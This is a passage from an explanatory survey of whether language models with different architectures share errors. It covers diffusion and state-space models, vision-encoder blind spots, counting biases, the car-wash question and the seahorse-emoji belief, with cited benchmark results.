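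Even so, DiffusionGemma did about as well as the ordinary Gemma 4. It scored 66–73% on school mathematics, compared with Gemma 4's 70%, and 93–96% on factual questions, compared with 97%. With about 30 prompts per task, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. Asaria and colleagues also don't report whether the two models failed on the same questions.

DiffusionGemma probably gets good results partly because it fixes a token only when it is nearly certain. Its uncertainty can be measured as entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability. When the model fixed a token, the entropy averaged between 0.002 and 0.012 nats, depending on the task. The error from treating masks as independent can't exceed the sum of their entropies, so even for 26 tokens at 0.012 nats each, it is at most about 0.3 nats by the model's own probabilities. In the states example, the first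 word alone has an entropy of 1.09 nats, so a model this cautious would be unlikely to fill both masks together.

DiffusionGemma can also mask a token again after choosing it, and did so 4,524 times over 600 answers. An ordinary autoregressive model can't take back what it has written. Lower entropy, meaning greater certainty, went with correct answers in mathematics but not on factual questions, though there were only nine factual errors.

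Other methods identify words that depend on each other and avoid filling them in during the same step. In *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026) added to Dream a small network that estimates these dependencies. It made Dream 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast, and its accuracy matched or exceeded that of the methods they compared it with.

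### What a fixed-size memory loses

State-space models have a different weakness in copying passages. They can copy only from their summary of the earlier text, while a transformer can attend to each earlier token in turn.

A counting argument shows why this must eventually fail. A summary of b bits can take 2ᵇ different values, and with a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ possible passages of n tokens. If there are more passages than values, at least two passages leave the model with the same summary. It will then write the same copy for both, and at least one copy will be wrong. To copy every passage exactly, the model needs

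b ≥ n log₂ V

Each random token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits to store, so a summary of one million 16-bit numbers could hold at most about 940,000 of them. That is far more than a short passage contains, so the size of the summary alone doesn't explain errors on short passages. The model also has to learn to store the text efficiently and to find the right part again.

*Beyond State Capacity* (2026), which studies why retrieval breaks down in Mamba, cites *Repeat After Me: Transformers are Better than State Space Models at Copying* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024). *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) lists other studies in which Mamba did worse than transformers on long texts and at learning from examples in the prompt.

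Training can limit a state-space model more than the size of its state does. In one task from *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026), the state that Mamba-2 needed quadrupled each time a parameter of the task, R, doubled, and reached 4,096 at R = 64. In theory, the state only needs to grow roughly in proportion to R. Transformers of width 10 to 24 could do the task throughout. At R = 128, no Mamba-2 model reached the target score of 0.8, and doubling the state from 8,192 to 16,384 lowered the best result from 0.28 to 0.19. A larger state can do anything a smaller one can, so this drop suggests a problem with training.

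### Why a running summary doesn't guarantee state tracking

Tracking who is in which room looks like an ideal task for a state-space model, since it updates its summary token by token. But *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* showed that the early versions have the same theoretical limit as transformers. The reason lies in how they update the summary h:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the new input, and Aₜ determines what happens to the old summary. In Mamba, Aₜ is a diagonal matrix, so it multiplies each number in the summary by its own factor. Halving a number and then multiplying it by 0.8 gives the same result as multiplying by 0.8 first. The order of room swaps can matter, because a swap moves values from one place to another, for example turning (1, 2, 3) into (2, 1, 3). The second term, Bₜxₜ, makes the model sensitive to order in some ways, but not enough to remove the limit.

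The original Mamba also restricts the factors to values between 0 and 1, so multiplying by them can shrink a stored number but never change its sign. This rules out the easiest way to track whether a light is on, which is to multiply a number by −1 at every flip of the switch.

Allowing negative factors would make the light switch easy, and using a matrix that can exchange entries of the summary would do the same for swaps. The second change requires much more computation, because multiplying two diagonal matrices with 64 rows takes 64 multiplications, while multiplying two full ones in the ordinary way takes 262,144. A practical design therefore needs matrices that can exchange entries without being fully general, and training still has to find the right ones.

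Hybrid models address the copying problem. Jamba combines Mamba layers with transformer layers, and Solar Open 2 similarly mixes ordinary and linear attention. The ordinary attention layers can look up earlier tokens exactly, which should restore copying. Hybrids still have the limit on state tracking, because stacking a fixed number of layers that each have the limit doesn't remove it. They are also closer to ordinary transformers, so we should expect them to share more of a transformer's errors.

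### Do their errors overlap with those of ordinary transformers?

These results concern the kinds of task on which each family fails. A user who wants one model to check another also needs to know whether they fail on the same questions with the same answers. Goel and colleagues measured this for one state-space model, Falcon3 Mamba, using CAPA, their score for agreement beyond what two models' accuracies would produce by chance:

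| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Among the base models, the most similar pair came from the same developer and had different architectures, which supports this conclusion. But the other comparisons suggest that architecture matters too. The Falcon transformer's similarity scores with Llama and Mistral were always more than twice the Falcon Mamba model's. After instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer was more similar to other developers' transformers than to the Mamba model from its own family.

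This is only one Mamba model, and the comparison isn't fully controlled. Goel and colleagues chose Llama and Mistral models with accuracy close to Mamba's, but they don't say whether the Falcon transformer's accuracy was also close. If it was more accurate, that could explain part of its higher similarity.

Studies of what happens inside the networks also find partial similarity. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the interpretable features extracted from Mamba and transformer models were similar. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compared which texts each model represents as most alike. On one set of texts, pairs of transformers matched 39% of the time at the final layer, while pairs that included Mamba matched 23% of the time. Even the weakest pair matched at least 35 times as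 often as expected by chance. Three quarters of the way through the networks, there was almost no gap between the two kinds of pairs. Similar representations make similar errors plausible, but neither study counted errors.

Nobody seems to have measured how often diffusion and autoregressive models give identical wrong answers. Kong and colleagues report something close, because they counted the problems that both members of a pair solved. From this and each model's accuracy, we can work out how often both failed:

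| Task | Pair | Both wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 49% | 40% |
| Countdown | Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | 63% | 51% |
| Filling in a missing phrase | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 13% | 9% |
| Filling in a missing phrase | Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | 18% | 11% |

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The diffusion models did better, perhaps because they can plan the end of an expression before fixing its beginning. Dream solved 48% of the problems, compared with 24% for Qwen. Dream solved 36% of the problems that Qwen missed, but Qwen also failed on 94% of the problems that Dream missed.

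Some of this overlap must come from problems that are hard for any model. Both diffusion models also started from the weights of the models they are compared with, so independently trained models might overlap less. The figures also don't show whether two models that fail the same Countdown problem write the same wrong expression or different ones.

Diffusion models might give identical wrong answers less often because their writing varies more. When *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on the same data, 93.4% of the diffusion model's 1,000 samples had a unique opening, compared with 3.3% for the autoregressive model. But the diffusion model was less fluent, and varied wording doesn't imply varied answers to a factual question. Post-training can change which problems a model fails. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training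 Weights* (2026) applied two kinds of post-training to one diffusion model, and each version solved some math problems that the other missed.

*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison possible by describing a single model that can write either token by token or by filling in masked tokens. Training it on both objectives improved the diffusion mode with almost no loss to the autoregressive mode. The two modes share their weights, tokenizer and training text, so any difference between their wrong answers would have to come from how the model reads and writes.

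## Do models that read images share the blind spots of their vision encoders?

Most models that read images use a vision encoder, often trained separately, to turn the picture into vectors, and the language model receives only those vectors. If the encoder leaves out a detail, any language model that relies on it will lack that detail too. Many early open models used the same encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, and shared some of its weaknesses. But the encoder explains less than it first seemed to, and the wrong answers that are most uniform across models have a different cause.

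### From pixels to vectors

The encoder first cuts the picture into square patches. A common version of CLIP divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Each patch holds 588 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The encoder converts them into a vector of 1,024 numbers, so this step doesn't have to lose anything. Attention layers then combine information from different patches. Finally, a small network called a projector converts the results into vectors that the language model can read alongside the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this as a popular way to connect a language model to an encoder.

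CLIP's training affects which details survive. CLIP has a second network that turns captions into vectors, and it trains on batches of N pictures with their captions. For picture i, the penalty is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

Here s(i, j) is the similarity between picture i and caption j, the sum covers all N captions in the batch, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Each caption has a corresponding penalty. The penalties are small when every picture is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. Training a model to reduce these penalties is called contrastive training.

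Suppose a picture of a dog facing left has the caption "a dog on a lawn", and the other captions in the batch mention a bus, a cake and a bridge. The word "dog" is enough to find the right caption, so the penalty stays the same even if the encoder gives the same vector to a dog facing left and a dog facing right. Captions sometimes include a number, as in "three dogs on a lawn", but the number only matters if the batch contains another picture of dogs on a lawn. Captions rarely give exact positions.

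Contrastive training therefore does little to reward an encoder for recording orientation, number or position, much as next-token training never pairs a token with its letters. But it doesn't force the encoder to discard this information. The training loss also applies to a single summary vector for each picture, while language models usually read the separate patch vectors, which may contain more detail.

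The abilities of early models fit this account. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave three leading models 51 tests that psychologists use to assess human vision. The models recognised ordinary objects well, which captions usually name, but had widespread problems with more basic visual skills.

### Pictures that CLIP can hardly tell apart

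In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for CLIP's blind spots by comparing it with DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions. They searched two large image collections for pairs whose CLIP encodings are nearly the same (a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum) but whose DINOv2 encodings are clearly different (below 0.6). They built a benchmark called MMVP from 150 of these pairs, with simple questions such as whether a dog faces left or right.

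A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures. Guessing would earn credit for 25% of the pairs, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. A model can do worse than guessing because the two pictures have different right answers, so if it can't tell them apart and answers "left" both times, it never gets credit for the pair. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly.

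Tong and colleagues then sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation, number and viewpoint, and tested ten encoders trained the same way as CLIP. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two types, one of them colour and appearance. The largest encoder, with five billion parameters, matched 33.3% of the pairs to the right descriptions, while one with a fifth as many parameters matched 39.3%. But each type has only 15 pairs, so a single pair changes the score for its type by almost seven points.

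They also found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two open models that use CLIP, tended to do badly on the same types of question as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is the main evidence that an encoder passes on its weaknesses, but with only nine data points, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.93. Some types of question may also be harder regardless of the encoder.

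As with letter counting, models can share this weakness and still give different answers. One model might say "left" for both pictures of the dog, while another says "right" for both. They would fail on the same pairs but disagree on every question.

### Crossing lines and overlapping circles

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) used even simpler pictures. Its benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks, such as counting how often two lines cross, judging whether two circles overlap, and identifying which letter in a word has a red circle around it. Four leading models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 24% for guessing. On the line-crossing task they averaged 57%, although the only possible answers were 0, 1 and 2. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether two circles overlapped even when the gap between them was as wide as a circle's radius.

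Most models did much better when the shapes or letters were farther apart, so these models had understood the questions. Longer reasoning didn't help. A version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons in writing scored 71.6%, and the ordinary version scored 72.8%.

Newer models score higher. The last four rows below come from a table that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published with its Qwen3.5 models in 2026.

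| Model | BlindTest average |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.9% |

Qwen ran or compiled these tests itself, possibly under different conditions from those of 2024. A developer can also generate any number of pictures like these for training, so a model that scores high on them may not do as well on other visual tasks. On BabyVision, a newer test of basic visual skills, the same Qwen model scored between 35% and 45%, depending on the test conditions. A similar table from Alibaba Cloud lists BabyVision scores of 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

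### Does a different encoder help?

If CLIP's training causes the blind spots, replacing CLIP should reduce them. Tong and colleagues tried this with LLaVA by mixing in vectors from DINOv2:

| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP pairs correct | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

When LLaVA instead received the vectors from both encoders side by side in its input, it scored 16.7% and followed instructions as well as before.

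This supports the encoder explanation, but the test favours DINOv2, because Tong and colleagues chose only image pairs that DINOv2 encodes differently. Scores also rose without a new encoder. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% and the original LLaVA 6.0%, although both used CLIP at the same image resolution. LLaVA-1.5 had a newer language model and about four times as many examples in its final stage of training. Adding DINOv2 to it raised its score only to 28.0%. Much of the original LLaVA's error therefore came from what happened after the encoder.

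Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, came closer to a matched comparison. They took four models with the same language model and different encoders, and tested each encoder both on its own and as part of the full model. These are the results for two of the encoders on four of the six tasks:

| Task | DINOv2 alone | DINOv2 in full model | CLIP alone | CLIP in full model | Guessing |
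|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in two photos of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 25% |
| Find the matching part of a similar object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 25% |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 50% |
| Match the style of a painting | 67.5% | 53.0% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 50% |

DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when tested alone, but it didn't produce the best full model on any of them. The full models also did about as well with a blank picture as with the real one. So on these tasks, a better encoder barely helped the language model.

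A difference in training could explain the apparent conflict between this result and Tong and colleagues' gains from DINOv2. In Fu and colleagues' models, only the projector was trained, while the encoder and language model stayed frozen. LLaVA's usual training also adjusts the language model, which could then learn to interpret the new vectors. However, Fu and colleagues found a similar drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoders for use with a language model.

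The comparison also gave the full models a harder task. To test an encoder alone on the matching tasks, the researchers gave their program the locations of the marked points, and it picked the pair with the most similar vectors. The full model had to find the labelled dots in the pictures and understand the question before it could compare the points.

### Information that the language model doesn't use

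Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also tested whether encoders capture what BlindTest asks about. They trained simple linear probes on the encoders' vectors from two small open models:

| Encoder | Crossing lines: probe | Crossing lines: full model | Two circles: probe | Two circles: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.5% | 33.1% | 99.8% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP (a similar encoder from Google) | 100% | 37.8% | 100% | 83.6% |

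The projector also preserved the information, since probes worked just as well on its output. For crossing lines, the encoder's vectors almost always contained the answer, but the full model did little better than guessing.

These probes had an advantage over the language models because they were trained on thousands of labelled pictures of exactly the kind in the test, and the language models were not. Probes of images also need control tests, as *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) notes. The results show that the encoders record crossings and gaps, but not that a language model could easily have learned to read that information. The results also don't cover the MMVP pairs, where CLIP's vectors may lack the detail.

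Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Tuning the language model helped most on most tasks. This shows where extra training is most effective, which isn't necessarily where the fault began. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) improved the accuracy of models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without training. They used the attention in a model's deeper layers to identify the relevant part of a picture, then masked the image to highlight that part. The improvement suggests that the models had often located the evidence before giving a wrong answer.

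The size of the language model matters too. The versions of LLaVA-OneVision use the same type of encoder with language models of different sizes. On BlindTest, the version with 0.5 billion parameters scored 18.8% and the one with 72 billion scored 45.9%. A language model can also make up for a weaker encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked parts of the attention in three models that use CLIP encoders. When this left the image vectors with less information about their surroundings, the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

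*SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures with hidden content that people can often see by stepping back or squinting. The models missed it at high resolution but found it when the researchers shrank the pictures. The paper attributes the failure to the many redundant vectors that a large picture produces. But shrinking a picture changes the input to both the encoder and the language model, so the experiment can't show which one caused the failure. It does show that both can do the task when the picture is small.

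Some confusions may also arise from how the full model represents images. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* identified directions for visual concepts, such as colours, in the internal vectors of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models. Moving the vectors along these directions could make a model treat a red flower as blue. The more two concepts' directions overlapped, the more often the model made the corresponding errors.

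### Models without a separate encoder

The cleanest test of the encoder explanation would be a model without an encoder, just as byte-level models test explanations based on the tokenizer. One such model, Adept's Fuyu, passes each image patch through a single linear layer straight into the language model. To isolate the encoder's effect, researchers would need to train two models on the same pictures and text, one with a CLIP encoder and one without. The comparisons by Tong, Fu and their colleagues only swap one encoder for another.

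Removing the encoder might not solve the problem. A model that learns about pictures by predicting their captions still gets little reward for recording which way a dog faces. The training data would have to include questions about orientation and position.

Developers also describe some models as trained with early fusion, which means training on pictures and text together instead of adding pictures to a finished language model. A model trained this way can still have a vision encoder, though the term is easy to misread as meaning that it has none. Qwen uses the term for its Qwen3.5 models, and ConfamNode's *Qwen3.5 9B quantized.w4a16* (2026), a description of a compressed copy, mentions their vision encoder. If Qwen's score of 97% on BlindTest is right, a model with an encoder can still see crossing lines and small gaps. That fits the probe results, but it doesn't show whether the high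 score came from the encoder, the joint training or practice on similar pictures.

### Counting what should be there

One BlindTest task, counting overlapping circles, shows a different kind of error. All four models could usually count five circles, but with six or more, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost always wrong. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted these larger groups, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, whereas poor vision alone would produce a variety of wrong numbers. The models defaulted to "five" less often when the shapes were pentagons. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has five overlapping rings.

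Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test around such expectations in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They used image generators to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar things. Five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They counted the altered animals' legs correctly only 2.1% of the time.

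The models could have got their perfect score on normal animals without counting legs. A model that identified a dog and always answered "four" would score 100% on normal dogs and 0% on five-legged ones, and the actual scores were close to this.

Across all seven kinds of picture, the models were right 17% of the time and gave the expected answer 76% of the time. When the researchers removed the backgrounds, the answers changed a lot:

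| | Correct | Expected answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With background | 17% | 76% | 7% |
| Without background | 38% | 35% | 27% |

The models gave the expected answer much less often, which supports Vo and colleagues' view that familiar surroundings prompt models to recall a number instead of counting. But almost half of the answers that changed became other wrong answers, so the models probably also have trouble counting, which their reliance on the expected number had hidden. Some of the pictures are also difficult for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time pressure.

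Vo and colleagues argue that the encoder doesn't cause the errors on the animal images, because linear probes on encoders' vectors could count the legs with 95% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the BlindTest probes, because an image generator added the extra legs and a probe might partly rely on traces of the editing.

The source of the expectation is also uncertain. *CounterCount* (2026), which studies the same conflict between knowledge and visual evidence, traces the expectation to the language models that these systems build on. Vo and colleagues found some support for this. Accuracy fell by another two to six points when they wrote the subject's name on the altered pictures. But training pictures also show dogs with four legs, so the expectation may not come only from text. Some expectations come from the picture itself. In grids of dots that the researchers invented, where one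 cell broke the pattern, the models often gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested, which they could not have memorised.

Optical illusions cause similar errors. In one well-known illusion, two circles of the same size appear to differ in size because of the circles around them. Vo and colleagues made versions in which the two sizes do differ. On altered illusions like this one, models were right only 24% of the time and mostly gave the answer that fits the original. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) likewise found that many models keep the same answer after an illusion changes.

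For anyone comparing models, the tendency to report what is expected instead of what the image shows is a worse problem than a weak encoder. About nine in ten of the wrong answers in Vo and colleagues' test were the expected answer. If two models each had that tendency, they would agree more than 80% of the time when both were wrong, even if their errors were otherwise independent. Using different encoders would do little to reduce this agreement if both models had learned the same expectations, such as that dogs have four legs.

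Better training seems to reduce the habit. Vo and colleagues saw similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok-4, but two open models trained to count averaged 36%, about twice the score of the leading models. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that collects benchmark results, lists ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% in October 2026. That figure needs independent confirmation, but if it's roughly right, the 17% average of 2025 no longer describes the best models.

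## Which shared failures come from common training data instead of design?

Competing models learn from much of the same public text, so they can share an error that nothing in their design causes. Vision models that report four legs on a five-legged dog are a likely example. Five tests help to separate the effects of data and design:

| Test | What a positive result would show |
|---|---|
| Change the tokenizer, keep the data | If the error disappears, the tokenizer contributes to it |
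| Change the architecture or training objective, keep the data | If the error disappears, that part of the design contributes to it |
| Change the data, keep the design | If the error disappears, the data contribute, and the design isn't enough to cause it |
| Change only the prompt, keep the weights | If the error disappears, the model was able to give the right answer |
| Ask people the same question | If people also get it wrong, the error doesn't require a tokenizer or a transformer |

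Changing the tokenizer, architecture or data means training new models, so researchers mostly do it with small ones. Changing the prompt requires no training, but it can't show where a failure came from. A prompt that makes the model write out its reasoning also gives it more computation, so success with that prompt doesn't rule out a limit on what the network can do in one pass. The 9.11 error is easier to interpret because one Llama model's answer changed when only the format changed. When models make the same mistakes as people, they may have copied them from people or made them independently for the same reason.

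### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a social media user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then put the question to many more models for Opper, a company that runs a gateway to them. In a single run, 42 of the 53 said walk. He then asked each model ten times:

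| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The models that recommended walking also gave the same reasons, that the distance is short and walking saves fuel, so a user would not have found the mistake by comparing their explanations.

In late April, the official ChatGPT account announced that ChatGPT could now solve the car wash problem. TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 still recommended walking, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini and Grok pointed out that the user has to bring the car. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* polled 35 models, which favoured walking by 22 to 12.

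The tokenizer is an unlikely cause, because the question doesn't depend on letters or digits that a token might hide. Nobody seems to have compared matched models with different architectures on this question, but Wunderlich's results suggest that the design doesn't make the error inevitable. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in four runs out of ten. GPT-5 was right in seven, and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in none. Models from one company probably share much of their design, so differences in training are a more plausible explanation for these gaps.

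### The same model can give both answers

Heejin Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, changed only the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials of each version:

| Added to the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role for the model to play | 0% |
| Details about the user's car and where it is parked | 30% |
| Instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
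| The instructions and the details | 95% |
| Everything | 100% |

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the reasoning instructions alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy to 100% (100 out of 100 answers). With the same instructions inside a long prompt like those companies use in products, the model scored 0% or 30%, depending on the prompt.

These reasoning instructions make the model write intermediate steps, so they don't show what it can do without them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this in seven open models by comparing the probabilities of the two answers directly:

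score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that understood that the car must come along would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop score, and was lower by a roughly constant amount:

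car-wash score ≈ coffee-shop score − shift

The shift ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across the models. The car therefore had some effect on all seven, even when they wrote no reasoning, but in six of them the tendency to choose walking for short distances was stronger. Those six switched to driving only at a distance somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" at every distance, but mainly because its initial preference for walking was weak. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only +0.9, and subtracting its shift of 2.5 gives −1.6. In Wunderlich's test, which used slightly different wording and asked for an explanation, the same model answered "drive" in only one run out of ten. When two influences are so nearly balanced, small changes in the prompt can change the answer.

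### Testing whether a better prompt really helps

A prompt can also raise the score without improving the reasoning, by making the model favour driving whatever the question. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. They score each model by its selectivity:

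selectivity = p(cautious answer when the constraint applies) − p(cautious answer when it doesn't)

The cautious answer here is the one that respects the constraint, such as driving. A model that always answers "drive" gets every question like the car-wash one right, but its selectivity is zero. Of twelve planned comparisons (three reasoning prompts on four models), only one showed a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small. Another prompt told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important object was missing. The model's accuracy on questions with a constraint barely changed, but it gave the cautious answer 31 percentage points more often when there was no constraint.

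Jo's results come only from the original question, so they can't rule out a general shift towards driving. The follow-up provides some reassurance, because all 100 correct answers under the short prompt mentioned that the car had to be there. Under one of the long prompts, six of twenty answers recommended driving, but only two of those gave that reason. Another five mentioned that the car had to be there but didn't recommend driving.

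Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, argue that models fail such questions because misleading details suppress knowledge they already have. They built 1,145 tasks, each with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by irrelevant numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the error 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected questions that had made a strong model fail, so the results don't measure how often models make this error in everyday use.

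Wu and colleagues took cases where a model had noticed the problem with a request but gone along with it anyway, and asked the model about the relevant fact separately. Each of the four models tested gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. These high rates are less impressive because the researchers asked only where the model had already shown that it knew the fact. Such cases made up about a fifth of DeepSeek R1's failures.

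They also report that weaker open models fail on largely the same questions, and attribute the pattern of overlap partly to how the models were trained. But they measure overlap as Uzan and Pinter did for letter counting, so models that fail more questions overlap more by chance. Two models that fail independently would overlap by 74% if each failed 85% of the questions, but by only 33% if each failed half.

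### Could the habit come from human text?

Wunderlich thinks models have learned that a short distance means walking. This is plausible because ordinary text recommends walking short distances far more often than it explains that you need a car at a car wash. Testing it would require training the same model on less advice to walk, or on more examples of errands that need a car.

The viral question has started an uncontrolled version of this experiment. Newer models can learn its answer from articles and posts about it, and in TechRadar's test Grok's answer mentioned that the question had become a popular test for AI. Newer models may therefore get the famous question right but still fail similar ones. Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average only 46% of the answers were the correct one, to drive. On a broader set of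 questions, 14 models were 61.5% accurate when an object had to be at the destination and 82–93% accurate for other kinds of hidden constraint.

People make the car-wash mistake too. Wunderlich had a survey company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% said drive. Some of the others may have clicked without reading, but random clicking could explain all of their answers only if 57% of the participants did it. Li and colleagues' trained raters did much better, correctly answering 96.5% of the questions with a hidden constraint, although their ratings also helped decide which questions stayed in the test. The mistake doesn't require a transformer, but these results don't show that models learned it from people.

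### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, users noticed that several chatbots insisted there was a seahorse emoji, although there has never been one. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji*, all six models voted that it exists. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, produced a squid, noticed the mistake and then contradicted its vote by explaining that the emoji probably didn't exist.

Some people also falsely remember a seahorse emoji. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes Reddit and TikTok discussions in which people were sure they had seen one, an example of a shared false memory, or Mandela effect. The article also notes that GPT's training material includes Reddit, so the model could have learned the belief from earlier posts like these.

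Theia Vogel, who published an analysis of the case, suggests another possible explanation. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes her as saying that people and models could both reasonably assume a seahorse emoji exists because so many other sea animals have one. In both explanations the belief comes from data, but the remedies differ. Deleting every false claim about the emoji would remove a copied belief, but a model that generalises from dolphins and fish would still conclude that the emoji exists. Asking models about other animals that have no emoji, and for which nobody claims to remember one, could help distinguish the two explanations. If models invent those emoji too, they are probably generalising.

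### Why the wrong belief produces such odd answers

The belief alone would produce only a wrong "yes", but some models then write a series of other emojis, correcting themselves after each one. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang that places the problem at the output layer. To write a token, the network builds a vector that resembles that token's vector. The output layer multiplies this vector by the vector of every token in the vocabulary, and the best match gets the highest score. For the seahorse, the network builds a vector like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but no token matches it.

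A small invented example shows what happens next. Suppose the vectors have just three numbers, for how strongly something relates to the sea, to horses and to emojis. One model builds (1.0, 0.8, 1.2) for the seahorse emoji and another builds (0.8, 1.0, 1.2):

| Candidate | Vector | Score in model 1 | Score in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji (doesn't exist) | (1, 1, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
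| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Models 1 and 2 both wrongly treat the seahorse emoji as real and have nearly the same vector, but model 1 outputs a fish emoji and model 2 outputs a horse. An autoregressive model then reads its own output, so it can identify the fish as a mistake. If it still treats the seahorse emoji as real, it tries again.

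Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, reports that Vogel found support for this account using the logit lens, which showed a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji" in the late layers. Spicker concludes that the model's knowledge is correct and only its vocabulary is at fault, so more factual training wouldn't help. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the model's belief that the emoji exists is false. A model that knew there was no seahorse emoji could say so using ordinary words already in its vocabulary.

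In heise online's test, Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly and mentioned Vogel's blog post, though they may have found it by searching the web. In another Opper poll, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 answered that there was no such emoji, while Grok 4.20 answered that there was and invented a code for it. The poll recorded only one answer from each model, but the results are hard to explain if no amount of information could fix the fault.

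Removing the tokenizer probably wouldn't help either. A byte-level model can write any character, but no sequence of bytes encodes a seahorse emoji, so a model that also treated the emoji as real would still have to write something else.

### When is a failure architectural?

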